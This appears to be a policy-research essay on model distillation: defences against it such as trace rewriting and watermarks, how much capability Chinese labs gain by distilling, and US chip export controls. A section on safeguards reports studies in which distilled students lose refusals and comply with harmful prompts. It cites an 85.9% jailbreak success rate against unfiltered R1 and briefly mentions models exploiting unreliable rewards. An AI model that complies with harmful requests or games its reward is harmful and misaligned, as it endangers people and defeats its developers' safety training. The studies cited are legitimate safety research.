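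| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, all traces equal | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the adaptive student's performance by five percentage points and the teacher's performance for honest users by about the same amount. The provider also needed almost three times as long to generate the text. The adaptive student only reweighted traces it already had, so a distiller who also sent new requests could presumably do better.

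Libon and colleagues did allow new requests. They found that cleaning up obviously broken passages recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without extra queries. With two requests per problem instead of one, the student's accuracy recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings. A provider can hardly forbid the second request, because honest customers need it too. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and attempts are independent, a customer needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$ attempts on average to get a correct answer, and more if some problems are much harder than others. A stronger defence makes honest customers retry more often, so the provider has to allow more requests from everyone, including distillers.

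Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues distilled very small students from teachers whose accuracy the defence had cut by a relative 10%, 30% or 86%. After reinforcement learning, the students of the 10% and 30% teachers did almost as well as one that had learned from an unaltered teacher. Only the 86% cut had a lasting effect, but it left the teacher too inaccurate for anyone to want to use.

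Newer methods rewrite the reasoning after the teacher has finished. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tries to keep all the information a human reader would want while disrupting training. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found its effect on students limited and set a more ambitious target. For a rewriting procedure $R$, teacher $T$ and student $S$, they want

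$$\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}}) - \mathrm{Acc}(S_R) > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Acc}(T) - \mathrm{Acc}(T_R) \le \epsilon$$

with $\delta$ large and $\epsilon$ small. In words, a student trained on rewritten traces should do much worse than one trained on the originals, while the teacher's answers stay about as accurate as before. They had another language model do the rewriting and searched automatically for the instructions that hurt proxy students most. Student accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, and the teacher's accuracy even rose. Paraphrasing the traces before training didn't help the distiller.

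There are reasons for caution in treating this result, the best so far for altered answers, as a counterexample to the whole argument. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter 120 billion, and the teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter corrected its mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do this. Ma and colleagues mainly tested students straight after fine-tuning, when defences look strongest. *The Distillation Game* also found that rewriting can seriously reduce the quality of the traces. And the rewriting leaves the final answer unchanged by design, so a distiller still gets it.

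Hartman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, points out that another weakness of altered traces is that distillers can recognise and discard them if they look odd. Hartman instead removes key steps whose content the rest of the trace repeats, so that a person can still follow the argument. This hindered student models from three model families. But large gaps would also make the traces less useful to people. As Javaheri and colleagues note, a mathematician who asks for a proof and a distiller who wants proofs as training data need the same steps.

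### Telling distillers apart from customers

A provider could avoid much of this drawback by sending altered answers only to distillers, but it would have to recognise them while they are still sending prompts. The data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published looks harmless on its own, and only the tens of thousands of variations sent across hundreds of accounts revealed the distillation. If a provider wrongly suspects a paying customer, that customer gets deliberately worse answers without knowing why.

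A provider can refuse to answer anyone's queries on some subjects. Claude Fable 5's safeguards stop it from answering cybersecurity queries, and they reportedly defeated one attempt to distil its cybersecurity abilities. Javaheri and colleagues consider the trade-off sensible for cybersecurity, but a provider could hardly do the same for programming or mathematics without losing most of its business.

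They are more hopeful about defences that examine many related requests together, but suspect that existing ones detect distillation only after it has happened. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Even so, a provider can see a pattern only after answering enough requests to form one, and the distiller keeps those answers even if the provider then closes its accounts.

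### Watermarks that show up in a student

A watermark doesn't prevent anyone from training on an answer. Its purpose is to let the provider show afterwards that someone did.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the common watermarking scheme, which relies on a secret key. At each step, the provider's software combines the key with the last few tokens to pick a random part of the vocabulary, often half, as the "green list". The teacher then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the preference if it is weak, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce. In 2024, Sander and colleagues showed that a student trained on such text picks up a weaker version of the same preference, and they called watermarked text "radioactive" for this reason.

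To test a suspected student, the provider gives it $n$ different contexts and measures the average share $g$ of green tokens among its next words. A model that has never learned from the marked text should score close to the green list's share of the vocabulary, $\gamma$. The probability that such a model would score as high as $g$ by chance is at most

$$P = \exp\big(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\big)$$

If $\gamma$ is 50% and the student scores 52%, a test on 1,000 contexts is inconclusive ($P \approx 0.45$), but the same score on 10,000 contexts is strong evidence ($P \approx 0.0003$). Open-weight students are easier to test because the provider can read their probabilities instead of sampling their text.

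A stronger preference makes the mark easier to find but the text worse. Xu and colleagues improve this trade-off by favouring green tokens to which a proxy student already assigns high probability, because a student learns these most easily. This lowered $P$ from 0.09 to 0.01 with the same teacher accuracy on school arithmetic. When they trained students on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, the evidence weakened as the marked share fell. That experiment used a very strong watermark, which left the teacher with 52% accuracy on problems where the same model scored 87% in *The Distillation Game*. A distiller who combines answers from several companies' models also dilutes each company's mark, because only part of the training data carries it.

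Ma and colleagues instead hide a rare association in 10% of the traces, so that the student responds to a secret trigger phrase with a particular target phrase. With five test questions, this method identified one student in every trial and another in 55% of trials. With 20 questions, it identified both almost every time, and it wrongly flagged models that had never seen the marked text in at most 2% of trials. An older synonym-based method wrongly flagged such models in more than three quarters of trials, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

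On 21 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was "finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, Fedasiuk reports. His statement doesn't specify the models, the kind of watermark or the rate of false alarms. "Watermark" might mean a statistical test with a secret key, which would be serious evidence. It might also mean that a Chinese model sometimes calls itself Claude, which could happen because its developer trained it on web pages that contain Claude's answers. According to a CNBC report cited in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), Bessent also said that day that the administration would investigate whether Chinese models were distilled from American ones, so the investigation had apparently not yet started.

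Even a perfect test would show only that a student had learned from the teacher's text, not how the student's developer obtained that text. A lab that bought a reseller's logs, or collected transcripts that users had posted online, would fail the test just like a lab that ran thousands of fake accounts.

### Models that show only their finished work

The argument starts from the claim that a useful model has to show its answers, but this leaves open how much an answer has to contain. A provider could return only a finished product, or let the model act on the customer's behalf and report that the job is done. There is good evidence that this would hurt distillers. In the school arithmetic experiment described earlier, the student model learned far less from bare answers than from reasoning traces.

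That result depends on the task. The bare answer to an arithmetic problem is one number, from which a student model can learn almost nothing about how to solve the problem. A finished program may be 3,000 tokens long, and it contains most of the decisions that the student needs to learn. The same is true of a legal brief or a proof. MiniMax's alleged campaign concentrated on coding, where the answer includes most of the work.

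Short answers are also useful for training. A student model can generate its own reasoning for a problem, keep the attempts that end in the teacher's answer and train on those. STaR (2022) similarly trains models on their own successful reasoning. This helps only with problems the student can already solve occasionally, so it works worst where the teacher is furthest ahead. *RECAST* (2026) tries to reconstruct usable reasoning when only the final answer is visible. A distiller that uses the teacher as a judge, as DeepSeek allegedly did, needs only the grade.

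The objection looks strongest for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using tools. If an agent works on the customer's computer, it has to send its commands there, and the customer can record each one. If it runs entirely on the provider's machines, the provider can hide its searches, failed attempts and corrections. A distiller would then see only the request and the result, not the hours of work in between.

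How much a provider can hide depends on what its customers will accept. Someone who wants a flight booked may not care how the agent found it. A company that has an agent change its accounting software will want to see what the agent changed, and will probably want to be able to stop it halfway if it misunderstands the task. Programmers need source code, because they can't easily maintain a program without it. A provider that hides more than its competitors may lose these customers, so the most valuable work is often the hardest to hide.

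## How much capability distillation passes on

Providers can make their answers harder to train on but can't make them useless for training, so the value of blocking distillers depends on how much a student model learns from those answers. Losing access to Claude would set a Chinese developer back badly if most of its model's ability came from Claude, but the developer would lose only some time and money if Claude's answers only replaced data it could have bought or made itself.

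### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, many developers thought they could match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning a free model on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They didn't need to query ChatGPT for their main dataset, because its users had already posted so many conversations online. The dataset combined about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT with answers from a research collection and from chatbots on public Discord servers, for a total of up to 150 million tokens.

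The students learned ChatGPT's style, but they did no better than the untuned models on standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and some scores fell. Crowd workers who compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, still rated about 70% of them as equal or better. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time and the student 81%. One student explained the difference between two training algorithms in well-organised, authoritative prose that was wrong throughout.

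Narrower imitation worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and trained student models on those instead. ChatGPT itself scored 31% on the test.

| Student | Untuned | Trained on general conversations | Trained on matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
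| 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Training on the matching questions closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two thirds for the larger one. The gain depended on whether the requests covered the skill and on how good the student's base model was. Gudibande and colleagues saw fine-tuning mainly as a way to get a model to use what it had learned in pretraining, and advised developers of open models to build better base models instead of copying ChatGPT.

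Their result applies only partly to the recent campaigns. The 39 billion tokens in the running example are 260 times their largest dataset, and the accused companies have much stronger base models. Gudibande and colleagues also thought that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's behaviour.

### Teaching smaller models to reason

Reasoning seems to pass to a student more readily than facts do. DeepSeek showed this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by fine-tuning open-weight Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples generated with its own R1 as the teacher. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems.

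| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled model scored within about seven points of R1 on AIME with a twentieth as many parameters. DeepSeek concluded that training a small model with reinforcement learning would require enormous computing power and might still not match the performance of distillation.

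DeepSeek could use R1's complete reasoning to train these students, an advantage that distillers of hosted models often lack. The students gained more in method than in knowledge. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 33.8% on the science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

A weak base model limits even how much method a student learns. In *The Distillation Game*, the student that gained so little from reasoning traces on competition mathematics had 3 billion parameters and solved only 1% of the problems before fine-tuning. With the best traces, it reached only about 16%.

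A developer with a very strong base model, though, may hardly need a teacher for mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Nature version of the R1 paper, describes R1-Zero, a sister model trained from DeepSeek's V3 base model by reinforcement learning, without any worked examples to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's. R1's additional training, which included examples, made much more difference to everyday requests. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, R1 scored 87.6 and R1-Zero 24.7.

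American models had some influence on R1-Zero. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't include them on purpose. To rule out reasoning copied from the web, the company repeated the experiment with a small mathematics model from August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. With reinforcement learning alone, the small model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

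### When distillation beats ordinary training

Distillation looks cheap in these comparisons because somebody has already paid for the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when this matters, by training teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They count the total computing cost of distillation roughly as

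$$C \approx 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T$$

Here $F(N)$ is the number of operations a model with $N$ parameters needs to process one token, $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the sizes of the student and the teacher, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens they train on. The three terms are the operations needed to train the student, run the teacher and train the teacher.

A developer that has to cover all three and wants only one student is better off training that student in the ordinary way. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student for the same amount of computing, but only up to a threshold that rises with the student's size. Past that threshold, ordinary training catches up, because a student with enough data can learn directly what the teacher would have taught it.

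By this accounting, someone who distils a hosted model is in a favourable position because the provider has already paid to train the teacher, and the distiller covers the cost of running it through API fees. Distillation also helps most when the student's own computing budget is small, so a shortage of chips makes it more attractive. Lambert makes the same point from experience, describing distillation as a shortcut to more computing for developers with more money than chips.

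Busbridge and colleagues also confirmed that a better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a limited student to match, and at some point the student stops benefiting. Their exact thresholds don't carry over to fine-tuning on answers from an API, because they studied pretraining with the teacher's full probabilities and measured how well students predict text.

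### Distilling agents

The reported campaigns increasingly targeted agents. To distil an agent, a developer records whole trajectories, meaning every command the teacher issued and everything the computer returned. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into command-line tasks for agents. They collected 8,100 successful trajectories from each of four teachers on the same tasks. They then trained two Qwen3 students on each set and tested all the models on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark.

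| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per task | 8-billion student | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude was the best agent, but students trained on its attempts performed worst. Claude solved the tasks in few steps and rarely looked at a file before changing it, while DeepSeek-V3.2 inspected, acted and checked. When Yang and colleagues excluded DeepSeek's inspection steps from what the student learned to imitate, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts scored 16.1%, slightly better than the one trained on Claude's 8,100 successful attempts.

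Distilling Claude's agentic skill may still be worthwhile. Yang and colleagues used only tasks that all four teachers had solved, which makes the comparison fair but excludes the problems that only Claude could solve, where a distiller would most want the strongest teacher. The experiment does show that for ordinary tasks an open-weight model can teach better than an expensive hosted one. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, similarly reports that in open research on reasoning the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected.

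All these students were also much weaker than their teachers, while DeepSeek's reasoning students had come close to R1. Even with 15,300 trajectories, the larger Qwen3 student reached only 24.3%. One reason for the gap is that an agent's early mistakes affect everything it does afterwards. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a small student of GPT-4.1 that got stuck on a web search, repeating nearly the same query, while its teacher moved steadily towards the answer.

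Recorded trajectories contain the situations the teacher encountered, but a weaker student soon encounters others. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), attention is therefore shifting from collecting more recordings to getting the teacher's guidance on the student's own attempts. With a hosted teacher, the student's developer would need access throughout training, and a file of old answers from a reseller wouldn't be enough. Access restrictions could therefore hinder this kind of distillation more than they hinder simple fine-tuning.

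### Going beyond the teacher

A model trained only to imitate a teacher is roughly limited to the teacher's ability. Reinforcement learning can raise that limit when a program can check whether answers are correct, because training can then reward solutions that the teacher never found. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning when it distilled R1 into smaller models, but expected that adding it would improve them substantially.

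Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that this is how Chinese developers make most of their progress. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other models. According to Beren, a teacher's answers mostly give the student a start, which a developer without a teacher can get by training on the best of its own model's answers, though this takes more compute. The harder work is building varied tasks without exploitable loopholes and graders that score reliably, and distilled reasoning helps little with that.

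This argument is most convincing for mathematics and programming. DeepSeek notes that reliable automatic rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model trained hard against an unreliable reward learns to exploit it. A strong teacher probably remains useful for longer in tasks like these, both to provide examples and to judge outputs.

### Distillation's share in Chinese progress

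The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the US agencies' September advisory as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy. Lambert disagrees in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The running example assumes 3,000 per exchange, and even its total of 39 billion would be almost twice the 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning dataset for Ai2's Olmo 3. Lambert accepts that data on this scale could meaningfully improve a model, but doesn't consider it a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies can do.

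Lambert's reasons are largely practical. Outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse, and it takes research to find out which ones help. Reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final performance, and it depends on attempts that another model can't supply. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of worked examples.

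Fedasiuk reaches a similar view from the policy side, although he wants sanctions on the companies that commit fraud. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and regards Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as homegrown. He writes that ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

Lambert and Beren work for organisations that distil other companies' models, so they have an interest in defending the practice. They also have first-hand experience of it, and R1-Zero supports their claim that reinforcement learning can produce much of a model's capability. The agencies' list of models that each company queried is evidence of effort, but it doesn't measure what the companies gained.

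The two positions are easier to reconcile if "core" describes how a company prefers to work, because a company may use distillation everywhere and still be able to replace it. Beren points out that American developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers could hire experts at home, but querying a model is far cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise expects that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent labs than for big technology companies with their own data. On this view, blocking distillation raises a company's costs but doesn't prevent it from developing any particular ability.

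### What DeepSeek's small number of exchanges proves

Sokhansanj gives another reason to doubt that distillation matters so much. DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful, yet Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than to Moonshot or MiniMax. He infers that DeepSeek may have distilled no more than AI companies generally do.

The count can't support that inference, because it covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service. Anthropic couldn't see requests to other providers or purchases of saved answers from resellers. OpenAI had separately observed accounts linked to DeepSeek, which could have used GPT heavily while using Claude only lightly. SCSP treats all of Anthropic's company figures as lower bounds.

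The 150,000 exchanges could be a substantial amount of training data. They equal almost a fifth of the 800,000 samples that turned ordinary Qwen models into strong reasoners, and DeepSeek began R1's training with only thousands of examples. Lambert nonetheless expects the exchanges to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model, and suspects that a small team was running an experiment. The exchanges' value would depend on what the requests were for.

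The number of exchanges with Claude is still a poor predictor of which company builds the best model. MiniMax had almost 90 times as many detected exchanges as DeepSeek without becoming the stronger company. That fits the view that engineering and base models matter a great deal, but it is also consistent with distillation having helped each of these companies from a different starting point.

### Why a narrowing benchmark gap can't settle it

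SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. It puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and about 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

The timing of the narrowing is weak evidence that distillation caused it. The gap shrank most before January 2025, while the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, Alibaba's, took place in spring 2026. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, though. SCSP itself warns that benchmark scores can't show how much of a company's progress came from distilling.

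Several other things narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that the companies with the most computing power have made many of the notable innovations, and considers how others might catch up by replicating them. A lab that builds its own reasoning model after learning that such models work has copied an idea without training on anyone's outputs. Lambert adds that Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently, which makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. The index also depends on which models are available for testing, so delays like those of late 2026 in releasing American models can narrow the measured gap without any Chinese progress.

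A proper test would train the same base model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, and then put both versions through the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's comparison of its 32-billion-parameter models comes close, but it used a small student and left out the final stage. The accused companies could run the full test on their own models, though they have little reason to publish the result. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, investigate whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities and whether open-weight teachers would provide the same help.

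### Whether safeguards survive

He also suggests that CAISI could study whether distillation transfers a model's safeguards or strips them away. Existing experiments have found both. In 2023, the student models that imitated ChatGPT produced less toxic text as their training data grew, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Their data came from ordinary conversations, which include refusals.

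A dataset for a particular skill may contain no refusals. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a medical model's answers, without any safety examples. They then gave 50 harmful medical prompts to this student, its teacher and the original Llama model. The student responded unsafely to 43, the teacher to 33 and the original Llama model to 23. The test is small, and the teacher had little safety to pass on because it failed on two thirds of the prompts, but the student also became less safe than the Llama model it was trained from.

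Harmless training data can have the same effect. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on benign tasks made students from several model families both more capable and more willing to comply with harmful requests. In *DART* (2026), a student learned to reason about when demographic groups warrant different treatment, but did not learn the implicit restraint that kept its teacher's answers safe. After further training to fix this, the student was more accurate and less toxic than the model the researchers had started with.

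So developers can restore safeguards or distil them deliberately. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on teachers' reasoning about safety and found that results varied between teachers, with no simple relation to the teacher's size or ability. Training on the smallest teacher's reasoning cut the general usefulness of a student with 14 billion parameters by about half. A distiller who only wants coding skill has little reason to go to this trouble.

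Hidden traits might also pass to a student. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on a 2025 finding that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. In the original experiments, this happened only when teacher and student started from the same base model, so it is probably a minor concern for a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers.

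Providers often run separate safety filters that check requests and answers. These filters aren't part of the teacher model, so a student trained on a hosted model's answers doesn't inherit them. When DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time on its own and 4.3% of the time with DeepSeek's filtering system. If the student's developer publishes its weights, anyone can also run the student without any filters the developer has added.

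## Chip export controls

A distiller can take its training data from someone else's model, but it still has to train the student on chips it owns or rents. In its February disclosure, Anthropic argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and that export controls therefore limit it. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. The controls slow Chinese developers down, but mostly in other stages of training, because fine-tuning a model on a teacher's answers takes few chips.

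### From the first controls to the H200 licences

In October 2022 BIS defined an advanced chip by how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data more slowly, and legally sold it in China. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test and introduced the TPP thresholds, which ruled out the H800. NVIDIA then designed the much slower H20 for Chinese customers.

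DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2026) cited NVIDIA's own records and complained that NVIDIA had enabled DeepSeek to reach "frontier" performance on export-controlled chips. Good engineers can weaken the effect of any threshold by getting more out of the chips they can still buy.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world on terms that varied by country. A summary on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, lists 18 favoured destinations, including Japan, Germany and the United States. For certain transactions, the buyer would have had to promise not to provide computing power to anyone outside those destinations, including by renting it out. Above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS would have required that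 promise before the first shipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, shortly before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule would also have controlled exports of some models' weights, but distillers of hosted models never receive the weights.

The government then relaxed the controls for one class of chips. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to export chips as powerful as the H200 to China. Under its new rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), it decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips don't. The exporter has to certify that its shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of what it has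 shipped to American users, and that the buyer checks its own customers for unauthorised remote use. An independent laboratory also has to test samples in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan go there first.

This relaxation applied only to buyers located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities elsewhere, so Alibaba might get a license for H200s in Hangzhou but probably not in Malaysia.

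Few H200s reached China at first. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported on 24 February that NVIDIA had sold none there. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced in November that it had stopped shipping and gave no reason. By then, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign it has disclosed.

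By autumn, the Chinese government was holding up more H200s than the US government was. China restricts imports of the chip because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's sales. If NVIDIA sold those chips for $2.4 billion, they cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's usual price. Earlier sales can't explain the difference, because so few chips had arrived by mid-July. The stockpile may include chips that NVIDIA had not yet booked as revenue, or it may be smaller than Reuters' sources believe.

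### Buying and renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use chips without bringing them into China. It can buy them for a foreign subsidiary, or rent them in a foreign data centre and send its data and programs over the internet.

Since November 2023, BIS has required licences for chips destined for companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are shipped. After the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters were unsure which of the older requirements still applied. Chinese companies may have used this uncertainty to buy Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. At the end of May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the requirement had always covered subsidiaries (Quartz, 2026). One anonymous industry source quoted by Financial News (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported this way in a year. The guidance applied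 only to future exports, so the companies could keep using any chips they had already bought.

Renting chips remotely was legal until very recently. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Singapore that it could not have bought and shipped to Shanghai.

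The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap by regulating the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. Morrison Foerster point out that a later change of use counts too. If an operator imports chips for Brazilian banks and then rents them to a Chinese developer, it may need a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original sale.

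The threshold corresponds to about 758 H100s, or some 330 of NVIDIA's B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. It applies to the total computing power a data centre provides to all such companies, so two small Chinese customers can exceed it together. BIS also adds up the totals of linked data centres, which share resources, balance work and copy data between them as if they were one facility. For example, an operator might rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta. Each site is below the threshold on its own, but if the two are linked, the total is about 16 million TPP and the operator's suppliers need a licence.

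Apart from this worldwide rule, exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence rules.

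Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS can't take back the chips they have installed, but it warns that operators without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That threat matters mainly to companies that expect to buy the next generation of chips.

The rule also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers. The text, quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), calls for "robust due diligence", including on direct or indirect ownership and control. A company incorporated in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese if its owner is a Cayman Islands holding company that belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen. Operators cannot protect themselves by not asking, because "knowledge" in US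 export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from deliberate ignorance.

Even a company with no Chinese owner could rent the chips and run a Chinese developer's training jobs on them. The rule's wording covers this, since it applies to computing provided "to or for" the companies concerned, but the operator would have to find out what its customer was doing and for whom. The wider customer checks by cloud platforms and model providers raise the same difficulty.

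The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, but Alibaba expects to be affected. The company has said it is relying on progress with its own chips to cushion the impact of limits on remote access, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

These controls work only if someone finds out where the chips end up. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range so wide that it shows how little is known. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a ring dealing in at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or seven times the number at which the November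 rule now requires a licence.

Smugglers also sell chips that BIS doesn't license for China. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee to the Commerce Department describes an alleged scheme in which defendants sold Chinese buyers servers bound for Southeast Asia, some with H200s and some with the more powerful B200s. The letter argues that if NVIDIA couldn't detect such diversion by customers outside China, it can hardly police the use of chips it ships directly to China.

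The best-documented test of enforcement is Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) describes it as a former spin-off of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, while Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Press reports put Megaspeed's deals with NVIDIA at $12 billion. Assuming each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would buy about 300,000 chips.

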